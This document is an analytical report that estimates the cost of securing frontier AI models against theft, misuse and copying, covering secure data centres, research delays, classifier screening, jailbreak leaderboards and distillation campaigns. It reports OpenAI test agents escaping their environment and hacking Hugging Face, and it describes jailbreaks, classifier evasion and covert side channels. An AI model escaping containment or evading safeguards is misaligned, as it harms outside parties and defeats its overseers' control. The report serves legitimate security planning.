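In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for SL5 facilities that only run trained models (inference). The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers check the most critical components with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. RAND concludes that proven technologies are enough to build such a facility today.

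A facility that does no training avoids several security costs. It needs no research workstations on its network and no screening of training data. Its software stays fixed, so engineers test it thoroughly once instead of continually reviewing new code. Fewer people need access, so vetting and escorts cost less. The main added cost is custom engineering, and the amount per facility depends on how many are built. If the design work cost a hypothetical $200 million, it would add the full amount to the cost of a single facility, but only $20 million to each of ten.

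*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similar design. Comer and Young began with what the data centre must not lose, then cut every step and feature it could do without. This left fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site. They also accepted that service would be intermittent and answers could arrive late. In their view, adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

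These limits make the design unsuitable for most of a developer's business. A chatbot with millions of users can't run on a system that answers intermittently, and a company that changes its models every few weeks can't use fixed software. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. If the example developer trains a model in an ordinary data centre and then moves it to the cheaper secure facility, a thief can copy the weights before the move. An estimate for the full period therefore has to include security for training.

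### What the US government pays

US defence contractors have to follow the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sets three levels of protection for sensitive but unclassified information. Its contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Defense had published cost estimates for each level a year earlier (Federal Register, 2024).

| Level | What the estimate covers | Larger contractor | Small contractor |
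|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One yearly self-assessment | $4,042 | $5,977 |
| 2, self-assessed | Assessment over three years | $48,827 | $37,196 |
| 2, outside assessor | Assessment over three years | $117,768 | $104,670 |
| 3 | Added security measures | $21.1 million, then $4.12 million a year | $2.7 million, then $490,000 a year |
| 3 | Assessment over three years | $44,445 | $12,802 |

The jump between levels 2 and 3 is misleading because the estimates cover different costs. At levels 1 and 2, the department counted only the cost of proving compliance, because older contract rules already required the security measures. At level 3, it also counted the cost of installing and running additional measures. For a larger contractor, that cost comes to $62.3 million over ten years before discounting, two-thirds of it for running the measures.

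The assessment figures are a good model of a bottom-up estimate because they show every hour and hourly rate. For a level 2 certification, the department allowed 200 hours of outside assessors' time at $260.28 an hour, or $52,056, nearly half the initial cost of $112,345. This detail also makes mistakes easy to find. One worked example for larger contractors ends with two totals: $130.4 million, which is the correct sum, and $145.4 million, which belongs to the calculation for small contractors.

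The much larger level 3 figures are less well supported, because the department took them from its own experts and did not break them down. Contractors also complained that the estimates for the first version of the scheme were too low, which is a further reason for a contingency. The department responded by adding preparation time, consultants and outsourced IT, and updating its labour rates. It still assumed in the revised figures that every contractor would pass its assessment at the first attempt.

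For a frontier developer, CMMC level 3 is a reasonable starting point for the cost of securing office computers and ordinary servers. The department's estimate of the hours needed applies better than its estimate in dollars. Its rate for a staff IT specialist is $97.49 an hour, while the example developer's average employee costs about $250 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, so the same work would cost more than twice as much. It would be a mistake to treat the $21.1 million as the price of protection against a top state. The estimate leaves out shielded halls and secure accelerators, CMMC is not designed to reach SL5, and the total is only about 0.1% of what the example developer spends on computing in a year.

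The figures for classified information are far larger and harder to use. The classification system cost the US government over $18.39 billion in fiscal 2017, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018). FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reported that contractors spent another $1.5 billion and that government spending had almost doubled since 2009. Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) noted that the fiscal 2018 report left out the cost. These totals cover dozens of agencies with very different secrets, so they can't be turned into a price per employee or per building. The cost categories are more useful, because a developer can check its own list against them. They include training and security management, which a list of equipment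 tends to leave out.

The closest official comparison for construction costs is the $30 million to $200 million that some Department of Energy nuclear sites each expected to spend in 2004. Those estimates give a rough idea of the cost of resisting an armed attack, but they are a poor guide to the cost of shielding a server hall against eavesdropping.

### A 40 per cent premium on the building

Without a price for a shielded AI data centre, a developer can assume a premium and see how much it matters. If security made the building 40 per cent more expensive, that would be a large premium by ordinary standards. The property firm JLL estimates that liquid cooling adds 10 per cent to construction costs and that a multistorey design adds 20 per cent in the Americas.

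The premium raises the total cost of the data centre by the premium multiplied by the building's share of that cost. If the building makes up a quarter of the total, a 40 per cent premium raises the total by 0.25 × 40 per cent, or 10 per cent.

Buildings probably account for less than a quarter of yearly costs. Epoch AI estimates that its model data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run, including servers, power and staff. Construction in the United States costs about $4 billion for 400 megawatts without the hardware, or $10 million per megawatt, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 for buildings converts that to a yearly cost of $1.3 million per megawatt, or about 15 per cent of the total. The 40 per cent premium then raises the total yearly cost by about 6 per cent. The 15 per cent share is approximate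 because Epoch AI takes its construction costs from a different index.

The result also depends on how long the servers last. If they last three years, Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year for the whole gigawatt, the building's share falls to 10 per cent, and the premium adds 4 per cent to the total. If they last seven years, the total is $7 billion and the premium adds about 7 per cent.

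Estimates of the upfront cost of a data centre differ mainly in what they count as the building. The consultancy Analysys Mason (2026) puts the building at about 15 per cent of capital cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* summarises an analysis by the research firm Bernstein, in which mechanical and electrical systems, such as generators and cooling, make up close to a third of spending. For Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin servers, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* estimates about 3,557 racks per gigawatt at $9.1 million each. The racks account for $32 billion of the $47 billion, which leaves about 31 per cent for everything else.

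| What the 40 per cent premium applies to | Share of cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed quarter | 25 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Building, yearly cost (Epoch AI, with ChinaTalk's construction price) | 15 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Building only, upfront cost (Analysys Mason) | 15 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Mechanical and electrical systems only, upfront cost (Bernstein) | 33 per cent | 13 per cent |
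| Everything except the racks, upfront cost (Digital Citizen) | 31 per cent | 12 per cent |

Shielding affects some of the power and cooling equipment, because every cable and pipe through the wall is a possible leak. But it is unlikely to make every generator 40 per cent more expensive, so the true figure is probably closer to 6 per cent than to 13.

Secure accelerators could add more to the cost of a data centre than a secure building would. If they raised the price of the racks by 10 per cent, Digital Citizen's figures imply that the whole data centre would cost about 7 per cent more. A 40 per cent premium on the building alone would add slightly less. Nobody yet knows what secure accelerators will cost.

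The added cost depends even more on how much computing needs this protection. If the example developer's $20 billion computing bill has the same cost structure as Epoch AI's model, a 6 per cent increase on all of it adds $1.2 billion a year. If only the tenth of computing that handles the most sensitive models needs protection, the increase adds $120 million a year.

### Adding security to a finished building

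IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on input from 21 experts, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that for some features it is the only way. For example, no one can add a new circuit to a finished processor. Developers can add a continuous shield to a finished building, but it has to go behind equipment, under floors and around every pipe and cable already in place.

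A retrofit can also put the hall out of use. For a 100-megawatt hall that cost $10 million per megawatt to build, the 40 per cent premium would have added $400 million at the design stage. If the same work happens later and closes the hall for eight weeks, the idle hall costs about $131 million at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt a year, less the electricity it saves. This makes the retrofit up to a third more expensive than including security in the original design, excluding the cost of removing walls and moving racks.

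Developers building data centres now have no finished AI security standard to follow. Current data centre standards rarely require enough control of leaked signals outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which recommends adapting a proven set of rules until an AI standard exists. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft analysis of the gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. A company that builds to today's drafts may pay for shielding it turns out not to need, but it may have to retrofit if it waits for the final rules.

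MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* finds that a retrofit costs substantially less if inspectors tolerate hidden channels that carry a few kilobits per second. The inspectors in the paper are monitoring a data centre whose owner may try to cheat on an agreement, but a developer that only wants to protect its weights could perhaps tolerate such channels too. At 8 kilobits per second, 2,000 gigabytes of weights would take about 63 years to leak. An encryption key or a short algorithmic secret would leak within seconds, so the developer has to decide which secrets the shielding must protect before it asks a builder for a price.

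### What "tens of billions" would pay for

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal to the US government published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo estimates that building SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". That estimate is for the last of three stages, in which government and industry would together build full-scale facilities that the government would own. In the first stage, government agencies would study whether such a data centre is feasible, including whether they could convert existing sites. In the second, they would build small pilots that run models but don't train them.

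The figure is for whole facilities, and Nevo does not separate out the cost of security. Ordinary frontier data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. If a one-gigawatt site costs $47 billion and security adds 6 to 13 per cent, the security costs roughly $3 billion to $6 billion, before any extra cost for secure chips. A developer that was going to build the data centre anyway should put only the extra cost in its security budget.

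The proposal also includes work that the construction figure doesn't appear to cover, such as research on tamper-resistant hardware, government help with staff screening, and quarterly mock attacks by intelligence agencies. A private developer's bill would be smaller if the government paid for these. Otherwise, the developer would have to pay for some of them itself or leave them out, and it has no legal power to run some of the background checks that a government can.

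## What slower research costs

The prices of buildings, guards and vetting don't account for the research that security measures delay or prevent. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, grants that a company has to hire people and buy equipment, but thinks security is expensive mainly because it slows everything else down.

The delay takes two forms. A postponement moves a date once, while friction is a lasting loss of speed caused by the rules researchers work under every day. Researchers wait for approval to run an experiment or use a new tool. They can't run some experiments at all, for instance because the output is large enough to hide part of the weights. Fewer colleagues can help because fewer have access to the model, and teams that may not share results repeat each other's work.

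If friction slows research by a fraction f, the developer is f × t behind its old schedule after a time t. At 10 per cent, it loses about five weeks a year. After 60 weeks, the delay equals that of a single six-week postponement, and it continues to grow.

Lost staff time is only a small part of the cost of slower research. Suppose 1,000 of the example developer's researchers each lose two hours a week waiting for approvals. At $250 an hour over 50 weeks, that costs $25 million a year. If half of the company's $20 billion of computing is for research, and 2 per cent of that half sits idle while people wait, the idle machines cost another $200 million. Neither figure includes the value of ideas missed because the right people couldn't talk to each other.

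### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next frontier model by six weeks, from November to January. He will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress ..." (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He described the delay as a precaution and said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it.

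Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that alongside the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already reassigned dozens of others, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is also replacing outside software with its own, written with help from its model Claude.

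The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In a passage reprinted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Amodei calls this number representative of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. Estimating the cost of these repairs requires knowing how long they took. The example developer would pay $4.5 million for 18,000 repairs at one hour each, or $36 million at a full working day each.

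Several other delays came with the announcement, and each should be budgeted separately. Anthropic has delayed the general release of some frontier models until its misuse detection systems improve, although smaller research projects continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also limited internal use of one model while testing continued, Sambad English reported. Amodei conceded that holding back models internally and commercially had led to costly delays, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI*.

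Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work are exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. If the new model would speed up research by 10 per cent compared with its predecessor, the wait delays progress by 1.4 days. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. On the same assumption, the delay would be six to nine days. He also wants legislation to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, and to limit the pace of development.

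Outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI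 training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The standards were meant to contain OpenAI's own models, but measures such as stronger isolation and tighter network limits also hinder thieves.

OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds a continuing overhead of about 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers, though the amount varies between workloads. If the example developer monitored a tenth of its computing in this way, the overhead would be $400 million a year. The developer should count this amount only once, as a direct cost if it buys extra chips for the monitoring or as a cost of delay if it takes them from research.

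### Dividing the delay between security and alignment

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports Amodei as saying that the company decided on the delay "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment. A security budget that included all six weeks would be too high, because some of that time was for alignment.

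However, Anthropic told investors in its October filing that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month to better protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced in November. If it is, security may have been the original reason and alignment a later addition, or the company may have left alignment out of the filing because the passage was about theft.

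How much of the delay to attribute to security and how much to alignment depends on how long each would have taken alone. Suppose the security work needed six weeks and the alignment work four, and staff did both at the same time. Without the security work, training would still have started four weeks late, so security added only two weeks. If the company was going to do the alignment work anyway, two weeks is the right figure for deciding whether the security work was worthwhile.

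The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing shared costs, can split a delay between two activities after the event. It averages what each activity adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. Security adds six weeks if counted first and two if counted second, so its share is four weeks. Alignment adds four weeks if counted first and none if counted second, so its share is two weeks.

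### The bill for the example developer

Suppose the example developer also postpones its next model by six weeks, and the model would have earned $100 million a week in profit. The developer had reserved a fifth of its computing for the training run, and other projects can use half of that. It moves 100 staff to security and alignment for the six weeks.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
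| Postponed profit | 6 × $100 million | $600 million |
| Idle computing | $20 billion × 6/52 × 1/5 × 1/2 | $231 million |
| Reassigned staff | 100 × $500,000 × 6/52 | $6 million |
| Total | | $837 million |

Under the Shapley division, security's share would be two-thirds of the total, or $558 million. If the alignment work was going to happen anyway, the security work added only a third, or $279 million.

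The staff cost, only $6 million, is the least informative line because it uses salaries the company would have paid anyway as a proxy for the value of the lost research. For a senior technical leader, that research could be worth many times the salary. The computing cost depends on how much of the reserved capacity other teams can use. It falls to zero if they can use all of it and doubles to $462 million if they can use none.

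Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on the invented figures. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). That rate of about $18 billion a year is close to the example developer's $20 billion.

The $100 million a week is harder to check. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 per cent, which works out at $142 million a week in profit. One new model could add $100 million a week, even though that seems high relative to the company's total profit, because the total is what remains after research and other costs that Anthropic pays whether or not the model is on sale. If the model raised Anthropic's revenue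 of about $1.3 billion a week by 15 per cent, and the company kept half of the increase after the cost of serving customers, it would add about $97 million a week.

### Lost or deferred profit

The developer loses the $600 million only if it never makes up the six weeks of sales. Suppose the model would earn $2.6 billion over 26 weeks before a better one replaced it. If a rival's model will replace it on a fixed date, launching six weeks late leaves 20 weeks of sales, and the developer loses the $600 million.

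If the developer's own next model replaces this one and is also six weeks late, the developer still receives the full $2.6 billion, but six weeks later. At a cost of capital of 10 per cent a year, that delay costs $30 million. The developer loses a similar amount on each later model until it catches up with its old schedule.

The loss can also exceed $600 million. If some customers move to a competitor during the delay and the model earns only $90 million a week for its remaining 20 weeks, the developer loses another $200 million. The total cost, including computing and staff, therefore ranges from about $267 million to a little over $1 billion.

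Industry conditions suggest that most of the profit is lost. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and no leading company has stayed ahead for long. The article also cites Morningstar data showing that the price of AI text processing fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. At that rate, a model released six weeks late would sell for about a fifth less, though the cost of running it would probably have fallen too.

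Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. He had written in October that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its model Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. He has an interest in showing that caution sets his company back, and he gives no dollar amount in either remark.

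Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what investors expected the delay to cost. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, and the company had already disclosed a delay in October.

### The argument that strong security is too slow to adopt

A six-week postponement is small compared with the delay some people expect from security that could stop a leading state. Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from such attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with them but explains their reasoning with some sympathy.

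A state has many possible ways to break in, so a developer has to restrict access to the weights, divide up knowledge of its methods, and control its software and staff. Each restriction leaves fewer people able to work on any given problem. Some traditional measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. For example, if everyone at a frontier developer needed a US security clearance, the company would lose many of the foreign researchers it depends on.

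When Brundage wrote, he thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its competitors, so a measure that slowed one company by 50 per cent, or made its researchers leave for a rival, would be untenable. The company would also bear all the losses from the slowdown, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

Most of this is plausible, but the conclusion depends on the size of the slowdown. A company whose research ran 50 per cent slower would lose a three-month lead in six months if its rival didn't slow down. At 10 per cent the lead would last 30 months, and at 5 per cent five years. Brundage says most single measures slow research by much less than 50 per cent, although adopting everything at once would be very disruptive.

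He would protect less, concentrating on the weights of the most capable models and accepting that companies will probably fail to keep a large share of their algorithmic secrets. Weights are bulky, and almost all uses of a model, including most research, are possible without direct access to them. Researchers could query a model and even adjust it through a controlled connection, while hardware limits what leaves the data centre. He would also spread the cost by having governments and companies pay for secure hardware and publish designs that everyone can use.

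Protecting only the weights would avoid much of the slowdown, because researchers could still talk freely about their methods. But some rules would still slow them, such as the draft SL5 standard's ban on interactive coding in enclaves, which would affect anyone whose experiments have to run there. This approach would also leave research secrets unprotected, even though they may be worth more than any single model. Anthropic, by contrast, is now putting more of its research into restricted environments. Shared hardware and designs lower the direct cost of security, but they save research time only if they are also easier to work with.

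The delays of 2026 show that two leading companies were willing to accept some slowdown without being legally required to. Both delays were short, though, and OpenAI's followed a serious incident, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a permanent loss of 10 or 20 per cent.

### Safety research under the same rules

Some safety researchers fear that strong security would slow their work at least as much as the work that makes models more capable. Much current safety research consists of testing the newest model, trying to make it misbehave, and checking whether monitoring catches the misbehavior. This requires many people, varied experiments and frequent access to the model, all of which strong security restricts. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, often produces large amounts of data that could reveal something about the weights, so a limit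 on outgoing data affects it directly.

Outside scrutiny also suffers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the same newsletter writer at thezvi, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

A developer can offset some of this by choosing which research goes first. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved research into its new secure environments, and Anthropic exempts such work from its 14-day wait. Priority shortens the wait but doesn't make experiments in the secure environment any easier. Interpretability teams could avoid some of the limits on outgoing data by doing all their analysis in the secure environment, if the developer gives them enough computing power and tools there.

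### Measuring the slowdown

Brundage proposes running pilots and publishing the results, since nobody will know how cheap good security can be until companies try. A randomised trial would be the most convincing kind of pilot. The example developer could divide its researchers into 40 teams and, for six months, move 20 teams chosen by lottery into restricted clusters while leaving the others where they are. It would compare how many experiments each team finished, how long each experiment took from proposal to result, how much computing stood idle, and how many people left.

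If the number of finished experiments normally varies by about 20 per cent from team to team, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 6 percentage points. The trial could easily distinguish a 50 per cent slowdown from a 10 per cent one, the distinction that matters most for the argument about competition. It could not reliably detect a 5 per cent slowdown unless the developer used more teams or compared each team with its own earlier record.

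Each group would need enough safety teams for a separate comparison of whether they slow down more than other teams. Reviewers who don't know which group a result came from should also judge its quality, because a team might finish just as many experiments by choosing easier ones. People would still be learning the new system in the first month or two, so the later months are a better guide to any lasting slowdown.

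The trial would miss part of the loss from secrecy. If teams in the restricted clusters stop sharing results, teams outside them slow down too, so the difference between the groups understates the slowdown across the company. Comparing each group's output with its output before the trial would capture some of the missed loss.

Anthropic and OpenAI are already moving research into secure environments in stages, so they could run something similar now. They currently choose the order by sensitivity or purpose, which makes the early and late groups hard to compare, but they could use a lottery to order teams of equal priority. An outside evaluator could also record the planned start of each training run before any postponement and publish only the length of the delay and the percentage slowdown.

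## Misuse, copying and the cost imposed on attackers

A thief has to break in to steal a model, but anyone who wants to misuse one can open an account. A customer can try to get past the safeguards thousands of times, often for cents a try. Because the developer can't tell in advance which of its millions of customers will do this, it has to screen all of them. The cost of safeguards therefore rises with every request the company serves, while the budget for preventing theft depends mainly on the chance of one rare event.

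A year's cost is roughly N × (s + w × v) + A × k + R. N is the number of requests, s the computing cost of screening each one, w the share of requests wrongly refused, and v the business lost per wrongful refusal. A is the number of new accounts, k the cost of checking each one, and R the rewards paid to outsiders who report flaws. Developers have published figures for the computing, the refusals and the size of rewards, but v and k have to be assumed.

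### The falling price of screening

Anthropic has published the most about what screening costs. Its constitutional classifiers are models that read a conversation and estimate whether it is harmful. They learn from examples that another model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution". In the original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one classifier read the customer's request, and another read the answer as the model produced it and could stop it midway. With both, the model refused more than 95 per cent of test jailbreaks (attempts to get past its safeguards), compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

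A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how Anthropic had cut that cost. Attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked harmless on their own, so the team first introduced a single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. It let through fewer serious jailbreaks but needed 50% more computing.

The savings came from screening requests in two stages. If the cheap first stage costs a per request, the better second stage costs b, and the first stage sends a share e of requests to the second, the average cost is a + e × b. In the first two-stage design, a was about a third of b and e was about 10 per cent, so the average cost was about 0.43b. The final design replaced the first stage with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing. The probe costs almost nothing and sends 5.5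 per cent of traffic to the second stage, so the average cost falls to about 0.055b, about an eighth of the first design's.

| Design | Computing relative to the older design | Implied overhead | Yearly cost to the example developer | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 per cent | 23.7 per cent | $2.4 billion | 0.019 |
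| One classifier for both sides | 150 per cent | 35.6 per cent | $3.6 billion | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 27.8 per cent | 6.6 per cent | $659 million | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 per cent | 0.8 per cent | $83 million | 0.005 |

Half of the example developer's $20 billion of computing is assumed to serve customers, so each percentage point of overhead costs $100 million a year. The implied overheads are calculated on the assumption that the older design in the 2026 comparison had the same 23.7 per cent overhead as the 2025 original. The overhead in the last row is close to the roughly 1 per cent that Anthropic calculated for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model, in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The percentage would probably be higher for a small, cheap model, because the second-stage classifier costs about the same whichever model it protects.

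These tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and screening for other kinds of misuse could add to the cost. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers on AI systems that use tools and act on their own in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, and found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and computing. Anthropic's final design was both cheaper and harder to beat than its first, so this trade-off can shrink as methods improve. For a new kind of misuse, though, a developer may have to start with a less efficient design. A cautious budget for the example developer would therefore range from $100 million to perhaps $660 million a year.

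### Refused customers, account checks and rewards

The original classifiers refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, and the latest ones refuse 0.05 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073 per cent for their own version of the older design, so most of this improvement seems to predate the new design. If the example developer answers 500 million requests a day and loses 10 cents of future business per wrongful refusal (both invented figures), these refusals cost it about $9 million a year at a rate of 0.05 per cent and $69 million at 0.38 per cent.

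An average like this can hide large losses. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists and chemists are probably refused more often than other users. If ten research companies worth $5 million a year each moved to a competitor, the example developer would lose $50 million a year, more than five times the $9 million estimate.

Account checks are harder to price. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for the routes fraudsters used most, which were educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, but it gave no costs. Suppose the example developer checks a million new business accounts a year at $5 each. If 1 per cent of honest applicants give up, and each would have brought in $300 of profit, the checks cost $5 million and the developer loses another $3 million in profit.

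Rewards are cheap by comparison. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a field. In July, OpenAI doubled its top reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Twenty payments at that rate would cost $1 million. Rewards also affect the black market, because a finder who cares only about money won't sell a jailbreak to a criminal for less than the developer pays.

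### What an attacker has to spend

Attacker cost is what an adversary must spend to succeed against a given defence. It is one measure of how much protection a developer gets for its money, which screening costs don't show. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker will spend c ÷ p on average to succeed. A safeguard that halves the chance of success therefore doubles the attacker cost. A developer can estimate attacker cost by hiring testers, without guessing how many criminals will try.

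Anthropic's testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final design. None found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. When a test produces no successes, the "rule of three" puts the true success rate below 3 divided by the number of trials, with 95 per cent confidence. Treating each hour as a trial gives at most one success per 579 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, an attacker would spend at least $58,000 per success.

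This minimum applies to an average tester, and the best attackers may need much less time. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage design either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has estimated, in dollars, the cost to attackers for four companies' leading models. It launched the ranking on 29 July 2026 with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

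The team assembled 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five fields (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks). It tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each model. Software put together 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one field. Automated graders judged the answers. Judged against human reviewers on a sample of 600, the graders missed 24 per cent of real successes and counted 2 per cent of failures as successes.

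The dollar measure is the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of jailbreaks an attacker would try before finding a universal one and by the number of attempts needed to test each. It is higher when the successful jailbreaks are very similar, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same weakness by chance than one of ten separate weaknesses.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Cost to find one in any field | Cost in a single field |
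|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, but over $14,200 for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, but over $14,200 for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in all five |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in all five |

The costs are based on the random search. The $14,200 minimum comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 jailbreaks works, the true success rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. A larger test with no successes would have produced a higher minimum. The table therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected, or how far either is ahead of Grok 4.5.

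The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. An attacker who tested every candidate in full, without a quick check first, would pay between $719 and $6,200 in the fields where the team found universal jailbreaks, but the models would stay in the same order. The amounts also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Because the measure includes the price of each attempt, a developer could double its result by doubling its prices, without improving its safeguards.

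Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful but often cost more. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. A wrong answer could be useless to an attacker, so the cost of getting a useful one may be higher than the table suggests.

An attacker who can use any of the four models needs only the one that is cheapest to misuse. Getting help with chemical weapons from Grok 4.5 cost $102, so doubling the cost of getting it from Claude would not change what that attacker pays. The higher cost would still protect Anthropic from being the source of the harm, and it would benefit the public if Claude could give help that the other models couldn't. But a developer that counts the public benefit of its safeguards should compare its attacker cost with that of the comparable model that is easiest to misuse.

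### The copier's bill

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude by distillation. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

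Anthropic did not say what the copiers paid. The blog post *So you want to steal a model?* estimates the cost from the number of tokens, the units of text (about three-quarters of a word each) that AI companies charge for. It assumes 8,000 tokens per exchange, all priced at $25 per million, which Anthropic charged for output from its most expensive model at the time. That comes to 20 cents per exchange, or $3.2 million for 16 million exchanges.

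The bill depends mostly on the length of each exchange. It would be $1.6 million at 4,000 tokens and $20 million for long coding sessions of 50,000 tokens. The copier also has to pay for accounts and for training its own model. If each fraudulent account cost $50 to set up, 24,000 of them would add $1.2 million.

Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic had earlier counted 28.8 million for Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The figures for the other companies below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*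 (2026). The bills are all based on 20 cents per exchange.

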